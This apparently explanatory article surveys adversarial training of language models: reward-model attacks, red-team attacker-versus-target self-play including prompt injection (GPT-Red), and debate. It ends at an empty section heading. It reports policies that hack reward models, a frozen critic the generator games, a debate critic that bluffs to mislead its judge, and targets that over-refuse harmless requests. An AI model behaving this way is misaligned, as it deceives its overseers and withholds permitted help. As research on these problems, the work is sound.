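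The same curve fits methods such as DPO, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this using GPT-4 to judge quality. Smaller models relied more on length, and correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality.

### Why a stronger reward model helps

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA report on training reasoning models, describes how training collapsed early with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers delayed the collapse with two changes. First, they averaged the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so that long answers no longer counted for more. Then they squeezed the rewards in each group into a fixed range to limit the effect of outliers. The table shows each run's best checkpoint before collapse and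 its score on ArenaHard, a test of chat answers. All three runs used a weak KL penalty.

| Training | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Averaging within answers | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Both changes | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The second change added 400 steps and 2.1 points, but the style-adjusted score fell slightly, so some of the late gain probably came from style.

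With a reward model of 72 billion parameters, training was stable without either change or a KL penalty, and the result was slightly better than with them (91.0 compared with 90.0). Those runs used a stronger policy, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table. But Wang and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of several sizes. The largest gave the best style-adjusted score and kept answer lengths much steadier, whereas the policy trained against the smallest raised its reward mostly by writing longer answers. Yet the smallest and largest had similar scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models (92.0 and 95.2). Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model will resist exploitation by a policy that is optimising its score.

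GAD's students, by contrast, did worse when the discriminator was larger than the student. Reward models and GAD's discriminator both learn to score a winning answer above a losing one, using the same loss. But in GAD the teacher's answer always wins, so a strong discriminator needs to find only one feature that distinguishes the student's answers from the teacher's.

A reward model has to predict which answer people prefer, whoever wrote it. If people prefer answer A to answer B 80 percent of the time, the ideal gap between their scores is $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$, regardless of how often the policy writes either answer. A stronger reward model estimates these gaps more accurately, and the policy gradient depends on them. The loss does not favour rejecting everything the policy writes. Wang and colleagues also added pairs in which a stronger model wrote the worse answer because they had given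 it a slightly different question, which made authorship a poor clue to which answer was better.

### Searching for answers that fool the reward model

A large reward model still has errors that ordinary training may never reach. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacker to find them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second opinion $R_2$. The attacker's reward for answering prompt $x$ with $y$ is

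$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-\text{a large penalty} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives the original policy's answers. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the target rates above average and the second model rates very low. Even a failed attack earns more if it comes closer to the threshold, which avoids the sparse reward of a simple pass or fail. In a test with a gold reward model, 93 percent of attacks succeeded. With equal weight on the two reward models the rate fell to 16 percent, and without the threshold it fell to zero.

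The attacker had only 8 billion parameters, but it fooled much larger reward models. In the next table, an attack succeeds if the reward model scores the attacker's answer above one that human raters prefer. The table compares the attacker with a policy trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Reward model | Attacker's success | Overtrained policy's success | Typical error |
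|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | High scores despite gibberish in a long answer |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | High scores for text without punctuation |

These results help explain how a reward model can be stable in ordinary training yet easy to attack. A policy trained only to score highly usually produces decent answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. An attacker rewarded for finding bad answers produces text that is much further from normal.

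Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by pairing each successful attack with an ordinary answer that scored above average and labelling the attack as the loser. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked that one. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the test with a gold reward model, their best score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that their scores declined later. The process took three times as much computation as standard RLHF.

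Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar to each other, as one would expect from an attacker trained by policy gradient. The attacker's answer also loses in every added pair, so with enough pairs the reward model could, like a GAN discriminator, learn to recognise the attacker's habits instead of what makes an answer bad.

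### Protection against other attacks

A model that resists one attack may not resist another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested how far protection carries over between attacks, both in reward models and in models that rank search results. Their attacks edit existing text. For a reward model, a program edits a rejected answer for up to 512 steps, stopping if the answer outscores the preferred one.

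The defence rests on a simple rule, that damaging a text should not raise its score. If $y'$ is a damaged copy of $y$, training adds a penalty proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\;R(x,y')-R(x,y)\big)^2$$

The damage can be typing errors, words swapped to raise the score, or an unrelated sentence. Tamber and colleagues combined all three with small shifts to the numbers that represent each word. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

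| Attack | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and moved words | 93% | 63% | 98 | 276 |
| Swaps chosen using the reward model's gradient | 95% | 65% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible swaps proposed by a language model | 99% | 97% | 49 | 83 |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 2.3% | 0.03% | – | – |

(For the last attack, success means the inserted sentence raised the score of a good answer.) The training did not include plausible swaps, which still succeeded almost every time but took more steps.

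The strength of adversarial training mattered less than one might expect. Tamber and colleagues tried a medium strength, chosen because it best predicted held-out preferences, and a high strength with penalties at least twice as heavy. The high-strength reward model predicted those preferences worse than one with no adversarial training. The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against each reward model and had an AI judge compare the policies' answers.

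| Reward model | KL penalty | Preferred to the ordinary policy | Ordinary policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium strength | 0.01 | 46.3% | 42.6% |
| Medium strength | 0.02 | 46.1% | 39.9% |
| High strength | 0.01 | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| High strength | 0.02 | 45.8% | 38.9% |

Medium and high strength both gave small but statistically significant gains, with no significant difference between them. The policies also drifted less from their starting point. Nothing like discriminator overpowering appeared, probably because the penalty only compares a text with its own damaged copy. Human preferences still determine how the reward model ranks undamaged answers.

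### Learning to catch wrong steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* describes a game in which a generator rewrites a correct step of a math solution to make it wrong, and the reward model judges whether the step is correct. The reward model gets 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator's payoffs are as follows.

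| Generator's step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Correct | Either | −1 |

Training alternates between the generator and the reward model, with five updates each. Half of the reward model's examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model still detects old errors.

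The generator's errors became subtler during training. In one problem, the task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 with a die whose faces change after the first roll. That probability is 1/3 if the first roll is odd, which happens a third of the time, and 1/6 if it is even. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it took the plain average of 1/3 and 1/6, which is 1/4, instead of the weighted average, which gives the correct answer of 2/9.

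The paper reports that solvers guided by this reward model scored 3.4 points higher on average than solvers guided by the best rival process reward model. A simple average of the benchmark scores gives a smaller gain, about 2.3 points. Training a 12-billion-parameter model with this reward model raised its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems to 86.8 percent, compared with 80.0 percent for a reward based only on the final answer. Enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the reward model. A stronger adversary is useful here because developers keep the reward model and can discard the generator.

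The paper also argues that training converges quickly to an equilibrium. KL penalties and entropy bonuses make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy, meaning that each player has a single best reply to any fixed opponent. The argument infers that the game as a whole is strongly monotone, a condition under which updates from any starting point lead towards the one equilibrium. But that inference fails for games in general. Suppose two players each choose a number, $x$ and $y$, and try to maximise

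$$u_1=-\tfrac{1}{2}x^2+2xy,\qquad u_2=-\tfrac{1}{2}y^2+2xy$$

Each objective is strongly concave in the player's own number, and the only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. But at $x=y=1$ both gradients are $-1+2=1$, so both players move away from the equilibrium. The penalties have to be strong enough to outweigh the players' influence on each other, and the proof does not establish that they are.

The theorem also concerns strategies, not the weights of neural networks, and the paper states in a footnote that it does not claim to have found the equilibrium. Experiments do support the stabilising techniques. Average accuracy fell from 85.2 to 80.9 percent without the entropy bonus, and to 79.2 percent without an optimiser designed for games.

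### A critic whose claims are checked

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) replaces the score with a search for one specific fault. A generator writes a biography or a program. A critic model names one claim it expects to be false or one test it expects the program to fail. An external validator checks the claim against Wikipedia or runs the test. If the critic was right, it gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

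An answer is fully correct only if it passes every possible check, which is the same as passing the check most likely to expose it. Writing $V(x,y,c)$ for the validator's verdict on check $c$, with 1 for a pass, the game is

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(x,y,c)\big]$$

If one of 20 claims in a biography is false, checking one claim at random finds it 5 percent of the time, while a perfect critic always finds it. A weak critic therefore lets bad answers through. In one run of RLAC, which trains the critic alongside the generator, the share of true claims fell from 65.3 to 64.1 percent while the critic was still learning, then rose to 88.9 percent. Checking every claim during training gave 86.7 percent and took 5.7 times as many checks. Using a frozen reward model gave 72.3 percent. On programming tests, a frozen reward model lowered one generator's average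 score from 50.8 to 49.1, while RLAC raised it to 53.2.

Freezing the critic brought reward hacking back. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent in three rounds, while a co-trained critic's share stayed above 39 percent. The frozen critic kept proposing minor variations of the same tests, and the generator learned to avoid them without fixing its bugs.

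In biographies the damage was easier to miss. The next table shows the results for a smaller generator.

| Critic | True claims per biography | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Co-trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The frozen critic gives the best percentage, but only because the generator learned to say less.

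### When the check itself is wrong

All four methods need something outside the game to decide what counts as an error, and each such check leaves some errors undetected.

| Method | What identifies an error | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | A very low score from a second reward model | Errors that both reward models share |
| Training on damaged text | Preference labels, and the rule that damage should not raise a score | Fluent falsehoods that the labels favour |
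| Process reward model | Rules that compare a step with a reference solution | Errors the generator never writes |
| RLAC | Wikipedia or program tests | Omissions, and errors the validator accepts |

The process reward model, for example, still accepted solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions did not hold. According to the paper, this was because the generator seldom managed to produce such errors, so the reward model had little chance to learn to detect them.

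A check can also wrongly reject good answers, and the reward model then learns to score them low. Adv-RM assumes that the second reward model is right whenever the two disagree strongly. Bukharin and colleagues found some support for this. Among the attacker's answers, greater disagreement went with lower quality (a correlation of −0.70), but among ordinary answers there was almost no relationship (−0.05). Human raters did not confirm about one in six attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, so a similar share of the added labels could be doubtful. One AI judge confirmed only 24 percent of the same attacks, perhaps because it was vulnerable to them too, so AI judges may not be a safe substitute for human raters.

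Wu and colleagues tested the extreme case by replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones. The share of true claims fell to 60.7 percent, slightly below the untrained generator's 61.9 percent. Their validator for programs was also noisy, but training still raised the average score, so a validator need not be perfect. Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones because they do not average out. If Wikipedia repeats a false claim, the critic is never rewarded for naming it, and the generator can keep writing it.

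## Do attacker and target models collapse when they train against each other?

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to settle on a few kinds of attack. Training the target at the same time delays this, and training against many different targets seems to reduce it. The targets usually still become much harder to attack, but they improve less against attacks unlike the ones they trained on.

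### The game and its missing reference

In red-team-versus-target training, an attacker writes a prompt, a target replies, and a judge, usually a third model, decides whether the attack worked. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe a version developed at Microsoft. The judge gives each reply to a harmful request a score $A$ between 0 and 1 for how fully it serves the harmful goal. It gives each reply to a harmless request a score $H$ for helpfulness. Leaving out some extra rewards, the players maximise

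$$\text{attacker: }\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[A],\qquad \text{target: }\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[1-A]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[H]$$

Without $H$, the target could get a perfect score by refusing everything, because $A$ would always be 0. With $H$, a target that refuses everything scores 1 out of 2, while one that resists nine attacks in ten and answers harmless requests well scores 1.9.

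Bullwinkel and colleagues compare this game to a GAN because $A$ enters the two objectives with opposite signs. But a GAN's discriminator compares the generator's output with real text, so it penalizes whatever the generator overuses. An attacker has no such reference text, and the judge scores the hundredth copy of a successful attack as highly as the first. The attacker is pushed to vary its attacks only as the target learns to resist the ones it meets most often, so this pressure is weak if the target learns slowly and absent if the target is frozen.

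### Attackers that train alone

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced the idea of using reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, which stayed frozen, with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar set-up in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* and had GPT-4o sort about 250 of the attacks using a published list of 35 tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3 percent of them, although the attacker had started from a varied set of requests.

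Other researchers have encouraged variety directly. In 2024 Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues added a reward for novelty, and Alex Beutel and colleagues rewarded attacks that differed from earlier attempts. Rainbow Teaming, also from 2024, uses quality-diversity search, which looks for a strong attack in each of many categories. *DACE* (2026) divides diverse red-teaming methods into these two families, rewards and search. Both families make up for the missing reference text, but a developer has to define what counts as a different attack.

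### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues also tried self-play. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and target. As attacker, it rewrites a request to make it harder to classify, and as target it answers the rewritten request. The model reasons before writing in each role, but its reasoning in one role is hidden from it in the other. A safety classifier judges whether the request and the reply were harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

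Self-play attacks were much more varied than those from the attacker trained alone. The most common tactic accounted for 29.8 percent of them, and the spread of tactics was equivalent to 4.6 equally common ones, compared with 1.9 without self-play. By a measure based on the meaning of the attacks, they were roughly a fifth more varied.

Co-training cannot be the whole explanation, because self-play without the private reasoning produced the least varied attacks. Sharing one set of weights also caused a problem that two separate networks would avoid. With a Llama model, the tendency to refuse carried over into the attacker's role, and the attacker refused to write roughly 25 percent of its attacks. Qwen models almost never did this.

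### A guarantee at equilibrium

In Liu and colleagues' game, the target's reward is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the target's. They proved by contradiction that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the target answers every possible prompt safely.

1. Suppose the target answers some prompt unsafely at equilibrium. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the target to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well.
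2. A target that refused everything would get at least 0 against any attacker.
3. The target could therefore gain by refusing everything, so this was not an equilibrium.

The result is weaker than it sounds. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, and a target that refuses everything already satisfies the theorem. The proof also treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, but language models normally sample their replies. With sampled replies, the theorem guarantees only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the best reply to one prompt is a refusal worth 0, while another prompt can get a good reply worth 1 or an unsafe one worth −1. A target that refuses the first prompt and gives good and unsafe replies to the second equally often averages 0 on both. If the attacker sends only the first prompt, neither player can gain by changing strategy. This is therefore an equilibrium,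 even though half of the target's replies to the second prompt would be unsafe.

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. The actual training also rewards format and keeping to the original request, which are outside the zero-sum game. The researchers treat these rewards as approximate limits on the players' strategies.

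Their experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The next table compares a 14-billion-parameter model trained by self-play with one trained against a fixed set of attacks. Both also trained on ordinary conversations. The first four rows give attack success rates, where lower is better.

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
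| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

The largest gain was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests. With a 7-billion-parameter model, self-play again helped on WildJailbreak (48.9 percent compared with 56.6) but did slightly worse than fixed attacks on HarmBench and DAN. Self-play also gave limited protection against an attacker that planned over several conversational turns. The attacker's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell only from 76 to 66 percent.

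### Does co-training prevent narrowing?

Liu and colleagues stopped their runs after about 200 steps, and longer training may produce less favourable results. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller target, updating the attacker 24 times and the target 12 times. Tava measured variety by the average difference in meaning between attacks written for the same goal. In three runs, variety fell to between 61 and 63 percent of its original level. Meanwhile, the share of goals on which the attacker's first attempt worked rose from at most 4 percent to between 58 and 85 percent.

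A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared this set-up with one that froze the target and one that halved the attacker's learning rate. The table gives the variety that remained and, in brackets, the share of attacks that succeeded against the original target.

| Training | After 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained target | 89% (50%) | 55% (84%) |
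| Frozen target | 50% (61%) | 52% (67%) |
| Co-trained target, halved learning rate | 100% (16%) | 71% (53%) |

Variety in the co-trained run rose slightly at first and then fell almost as far as in the frozen run. Stopping after 12 updates would have led to the conclusion that co-training prevents narrowing. There was only one run of each kind, and the first two differed noticeably even before the target's first update, so the exact timing is uncertain. But the three earlier runs support the conclusion that co-training does not prevent narrowing in this set-up.

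Tava traces the narrowing to the reward, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure. From the first update, successful attacks on a goal resembled each other more than attacks on that goal generally did. New attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others. A policy gradient reinforces such an advantage at each update. By the end of the co-trained run, more than 80 percent of the training attacks began with the same four words. This explanation fits the records, but Tava did not test it by changing the reward.

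The target may also have learned too slowly to make the attacker keep changing its attacks. Each target update took only about 12 steps, and late in training 57 to 65 percent of attacks still succeeded.

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same narrowing in their co-training and tried two remedies that act on the entropy of individual words. An entropy bonus helped slightly but was hard to tune. The other method kept entropy stable but left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can phrase one strategy in many ways, so varied wording does not imply varied attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a useful bonus would have to reward new strategies. In Tava's runs, attacks on the same goal shared hardly any three-word sequences even as their meanings converged, so a measure such as Self-BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, could miss this kind of collapse.

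### Many targets instead of one

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's much larger version of the game, which used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The game mainly involves prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the target reads while working for a user. The attacker can test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack, and only the final attack counts.

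Wallace and colleagues report that in preliminary runs with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. They found that training it against many targets, especially ones with different strengths, encouraged it to look for each target's weaknesses. They give no figures for the collapse, but in one demonstration they trained an attacker against nine frozen targets and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor them to particular targets.

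The ability to test drafts probably matters here. Suppose there are two kinds of attack, X and Y, and two equally common targets, one that resists X and one that resists Y.

| Attacker's strategy | Success against the target that resists X | Success against the target that resists Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| X or Y at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Test the target, then choose | 100% | 100% | 100% |

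If the attacker can't test which target it faces, mixing the attacks gets no more reward than always using X, so it has no reason to keep both. It needs both once it can tell the targets apart. If a third attack worked on both targets, the attacker could again rely on that attack alone, which may be why targets with different strengths helped most.

Other work also avoids relying on a single fixed opponent. *ACEA* (2026) describes Active Attacks, a method that periodically makes the target more resistant while the attacker trains. The position paper *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) proposes scoring each attacker and each defender against the whole opposing population, so that none does well by exploiting one rival.

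### Progress or cycling?

In a smaller controlled run, the GPT-Red team saw the attacker's success rate fall whenever the target learned to resist its current strategy, then recover as the attacker found another. Such swings could mean that the two models were only cycling through strategies, as some image GANs do. To check, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of both models throughout training and tested them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better against every saved target, including the early ones, whereas a cycling attacker would have lost its ability to beat some of them. Attackers trained against a fixed target were good mainly against that target and collapsed more often.

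The targets improved too. Their resistance to attacks they had not trained on rose fairly steadily and ended higher than that of targets trained against frozen attackers. Those frozen attackers were ordinary models prompted to attack, with no attack training. The comparison therefore shows that trained attackers are more useful than prompted ones, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of training the attacker and target together.

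### Wins that don't count

Both players can find ways to earn reward without doing what developers want. An attacker in a simulated office might win by editing a part of the system that no real attacker could reach. Wallace and colleagues use a mix of programs and language models to detect such attacks, and give them a reward of 0. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the attacker no credit for its prompt if it has answered the harmful request itself instead of writing something for the target to answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker was supposed to rewrite requests without changing their intent, but when it trained alone against a frozen target, only about 60 percent of its rewrites kept the original intent.

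These validity checks serve part of the purpose of real text in a GAN, because they define what an acceptable attack looks like, but they don't make acceptable attacks varied.

A target can learn to avoid attacks by simply refusing requests, so GPT-Red's targets also earn reward for completing the user's original task. Liu and colleagues penalise refusals of harmless requests, and their attacker disguises some harmless requests as harmful ones to make the distinction harder. But a Llama model trained by self-play without private reasoning still answered only 53 percent of these disguised requests, compared with 94 percent for the full method. Excessive refusal can also occur without a game between attacker and target. Liu and colleagues tested a rival safety method, LLM-LAT, which made the same Llama model very hard to attack but cut the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding requests it answered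 from 92.4 percent to 0.4 percent.

### When the target nearly always wins

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the target dominates if both models start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The discriminator had a similar advantage in text GANs. To correct this, they first train the attacker against a frozen target, which resembles GAN pretraining. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against the finished target 22 percent of the time with this head start and 32 percent without it, but results varied so much between the three runs of each version that the size of the benefit is uncertain. A stronger attacker also seemed to help. Increasing its size from 7 to 14 billion parameters lowered the attack success rate on the same test from 31.7 to 21.2 percent, though the share of harmless requests the target answered also fell, from 95.6 to 88.8 percent.

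When the target is dominant, rewards are sparse and the attacker has little to learn from, because it learns only from groups of attacks that contain both successes and failures. In Tava's first study, each group had 16 attacks on the same goal. Early on, when about 4 percent of attacks succeeded, 39 percent of groups contained both successes and failures. By the end, when 40 percent of attacks succeeded, 89 percent of groups contained both. The early share would have been about 50 percent if every goal had been equally difficult, but successes clustered on the easier goals.

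Graded scores can keep an attacker learning before its first success. Bullwinkel and colleagues score each reply for how far it goes towards the harmful goal, and each attacker prompt for staying on that goal and following its assigned strategy. In multi-turn conversations they score each turn separately, which makes it easier to identify the turns that helped. One of their attackers almost never succeeded before training, but afterwards it succeeded on 71 to 79 percent of goals with a single message to GPT-4.1.

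Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to provide a better learning signal for the next attacker, creating a cycle of improvement. This cycle can continue only while some attacks succeed. GPT-Red is less likely to run out of successes because it can refine an attack over many tries and also trains against older, weaker targets. But what it learns from older targets may not help much against the newest one.

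### GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out whole datasets and all agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50 percent of the attacks in every held-out set, with a high of 89 percent.

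In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked successive OpenAI models in scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, testing drafts of its attacks on each model. Its success rate fell with each generation and was below 4 percent for GPT-5.6. The models lacked the additional protections of a deployed product, so real attacks might succeed even less often. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that human competitors had written for the original event, although the grading program wrongly counted one as a success.

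GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The result below 4 percent therefore shows how well GPT-5.6 withstands an attacker whose style it saw in training. Training a new attacker against a frozen GPT-5.6 would be a harder test and show whether the model had become robust in general or mainly to GPT-Red.

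## What happens when models are trained to debate before a judge?

Training models to debate can make their answers more accurate and slow the exploitation of a weak judge. But in recent experiments, the model that argues against an answer has tended to win by misleading the judge. The clearest success came only after researchers limited how much that model could write.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train models on questions whose answers people cannot check on their own.

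1. Two players see a question, and each states an answer. Both may give the same answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge reads the debate and decides which player gave the most useful true information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One player answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali". The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first player has no answer to that, Bali wins, and the judge doesn't have to compare every feature of the two places.

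Reinforcement learning makes winning statements more likely. Both players can be copies of one model, so each faces a stronger opponent as the model improves. After training, a developer can drop the debate and use only the opening answer. If false answers lose debates, the model should learn to give true ones. This depends on the claim that, in such a game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues used an analogy with complexity theory to show what debate could achieve in principle, but they considered the claim itself an empirical question.

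"AI Safety via Debate" tested the game on pictures of handwritten digits instead of language. The judge was a small network that saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When two players who could see the whole picture took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge sided with the honest player 88.9 percent of the time. The honest player won 90.4 percent of games when moving second and 87.4 percent when moving first. That gap widened to 14 points when the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. The players chose pixels by searching ahead and did no learning, so the experiment tested the game but did not test training models to play it.

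### A judge between the players

In a GAN, the discriminator is both the generator's opponent and its scorer. In debate, the players argue against each other and a separate judge scores them. In the main 2026 experiments, a proposer answers a question and a critic attacks the answer. The proposer is rewarded if the judge accepts the answer, and the critic is rewarded if the judge rejects it. RLAC's game has the same form, but its verdicts come from Wikipedia or a program's tests, so a critic earns nothing by naming a fault that doesn't exist. In debate, the critic gets the full reward for an invented fault if the judge believes it.

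The judge's weights usually stay frozen. The judge could learn alongside the players only if someone supplied the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody can. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed for this reason. A frozen scorer is normally vulnerable to reward hacking, as GAD's frozen discriminator was. The critic is supposed to prevent this by exposing each new trick as the proposer learns it, which gives the judge better evidence without retraining it.

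The version with a proposer and a critic lacks a safeguard of the original game. Irving and colleagues let both players choose what to argue so that neither would have to fool the judge to win. A critic who gains only when the judge rejects the proposer's answer has to argue against it even when it is correct. If the proposer is right 75 percent of the time and the judge makes no mistakes, the critic wins 25 percent of debates. It can win more only by getting the judge to reject correct answers, and the incentive to do so grows as the proposer improves.

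Irving and colleagues cited the success of image GANs as one reason for optimism about competitive training. They also described how training might cycle if both players learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither tells any. One player could then go back to lying and win for a while. The researchers suggested that training against a pool of earlier opponents might help.

### An early gain in judge accuracy

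*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an early positive result. The debaters, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, argued about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted from each story. One debater had to argue for the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and the other for a tempting wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts and then frozen.

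Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters with DPO on pairs of their own speeches, where the preferred speech was the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained than before. For comparison, they also trained "consultants", who argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. The consultants became more persuasive, but the judge did not become more accurate.

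The debaters learned to use evidence. Their speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words after training, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' gains also carried over to a different judge much better than the consultants' did, which suggests the consultants learned the particular weaknesses of the judge they trained against.

Refutation, which is central to the original proposal, seems to have contributed little. The judge was right in 77 percent of debates, and in 75 percent of cases where it read two consultants' speeches side by side. It was equally accurate in debates with a single round of speeches, where neither debater could reply to the other. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers. These debaters could not choose their answers either, so the experiment could not show whether debate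 teaches a model to answer correctly.

### A critic that learned to bluff

Later experiments let the proposer write its own answer. In 2026 Wells and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics. Both started from Qwen3-30B, and the judge was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In the shorter version of the game, the critic responded once to the proposed solution. In the longer version, the proposer could then reply, and the critic responded again. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compare this study with their own in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

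The proposer's solutions became more accurate in both versions. With the Llama judge, its accuracy ended up between those of a proposer trained without a critic and one trained on the known answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. In the longer game it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then denounced it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer respond. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. With a stronger judge, another copy of Qwen3-30B, the same thing happened more slowly.

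It may seem odd that the proposer kept improving while the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues measure a judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which helps to explain this. Let $h$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts, $k$ the share of all answers that are correct, and $r$ the share of all answers that it accepts. The coefficient is then

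$$\mathrm{MCC}=(h-f)\sqrt{\frac{k(1-k)}{r(1-r)}}$$

The score is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. The next table shows three invented judges who each see 100 answers, 70 of them correct.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
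| Fooled by the critic | 20 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The last two judges are about equally unreliable, but they affect the proposer's training differently. A judge fooled by the critic still accepts 29 percent of correct answers and only 3 percent of wrong ones. The policy gradient depends on the difference between these rates, so training still favors correct answers. A judge fooled by the proposer accepts 99 percent of correct answers and 83 percent of wrong ones, which gives the proposer less incentive to get the mathematics right. A critic that misleads the judge can therefore make its verdicts unreliable without immediately making the proposer worse.

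Wells and colleagues blamed the rules of the debate more than the particular models. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, has no separate reason to be honest, and always speaks last. They suggested penalising the critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious, or having both players give their final statements at the same time. They hadn't yet tried either change, and the results they reported came from a single random seed.

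### Google DeepMind's experiment

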